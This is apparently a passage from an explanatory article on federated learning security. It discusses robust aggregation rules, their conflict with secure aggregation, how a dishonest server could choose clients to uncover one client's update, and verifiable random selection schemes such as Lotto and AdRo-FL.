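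The original model also assumes that the server knows the attacker's payoff. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues have since developed an algorithm that approaches the equilibrium without this knowledge, but it still assumes that the attacker wants its answers accepted. A competitor willing to give up its payment to halt the training violates this assumption, so the limits for a hostile majority apply again.

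### What the server has to see

Most selection rules require each client's individual update, so they conflict with secure aggregation, a common privacy protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Some systems use it because updates can reveal information about the data behind them. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 0.8 and 1.2 and agree on 7, they send 7.8 and −5.8. The server can compute the total, 2.0, but not either client's update.

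The same protocol would conceal an attacker's −54. Krum needs the distances between updates, SMEA needs their covariance, and FLTrust needs each update's direction, so none of them can run on the total alone. The server could apply a robust rule to the totals of small groups, as in bucketing, but this raises the share of the rule's inputs that attackers can corrupt. If ten of 100 clients are hostile and the server forms 20 random groups of five, about 42% of the groups contain at least one attacker on average, and in the worst case half do.

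A length limit is easier to reconcile with privacy, because each client can prove that its hidden update is short enough without comparing it with anyone else's. Five of the nine industrial platforms in Chen and colleagues' list don't offer secure aggregation, so their operators could inspect updates, but their clients have to trust the server with more information.

That trust may be misplaced. Secure aggregation hides one client's update among the others, but a dishonest server can choose the other clients. If it fills nine of ten places with clients it controls, it can subtract their known updates from the total and recover the tenth client's update. The server can therefore attack an honest client using the same power to select clients that minimax rules use to keep attackers out.

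In Lotto, a system that Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, each client uses a random number that others can verify to determine whether it will take part, so the server can't choose clients that collude with it. This keeps the share of compromised participants close to their share of all clients. When the server legitimately prefers certain clients, such as fast ones, Lotto lets it narrow the pool first and then draws from that pool at random.

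AdRo-FL, a 2025 system, also combines ranking with a verifiable draw. The server shortlists the most useful clients, and a verifiable random function is then used to draw the participants from that shortlist. For organisations whose clients form groups that trust one another, the system instead requires a minimum number of participants from each group.

The more the server is allowed to narrow the pool, the less protection is left. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clients work for a dishonest server. If the server may exclude 200 clients and removes only honest ones, its accomplices make up 6.25% of the remaining pool, up from 5%. If it may keep just the 100 clients it claims to trust most, its accomplices can make up half the pool.
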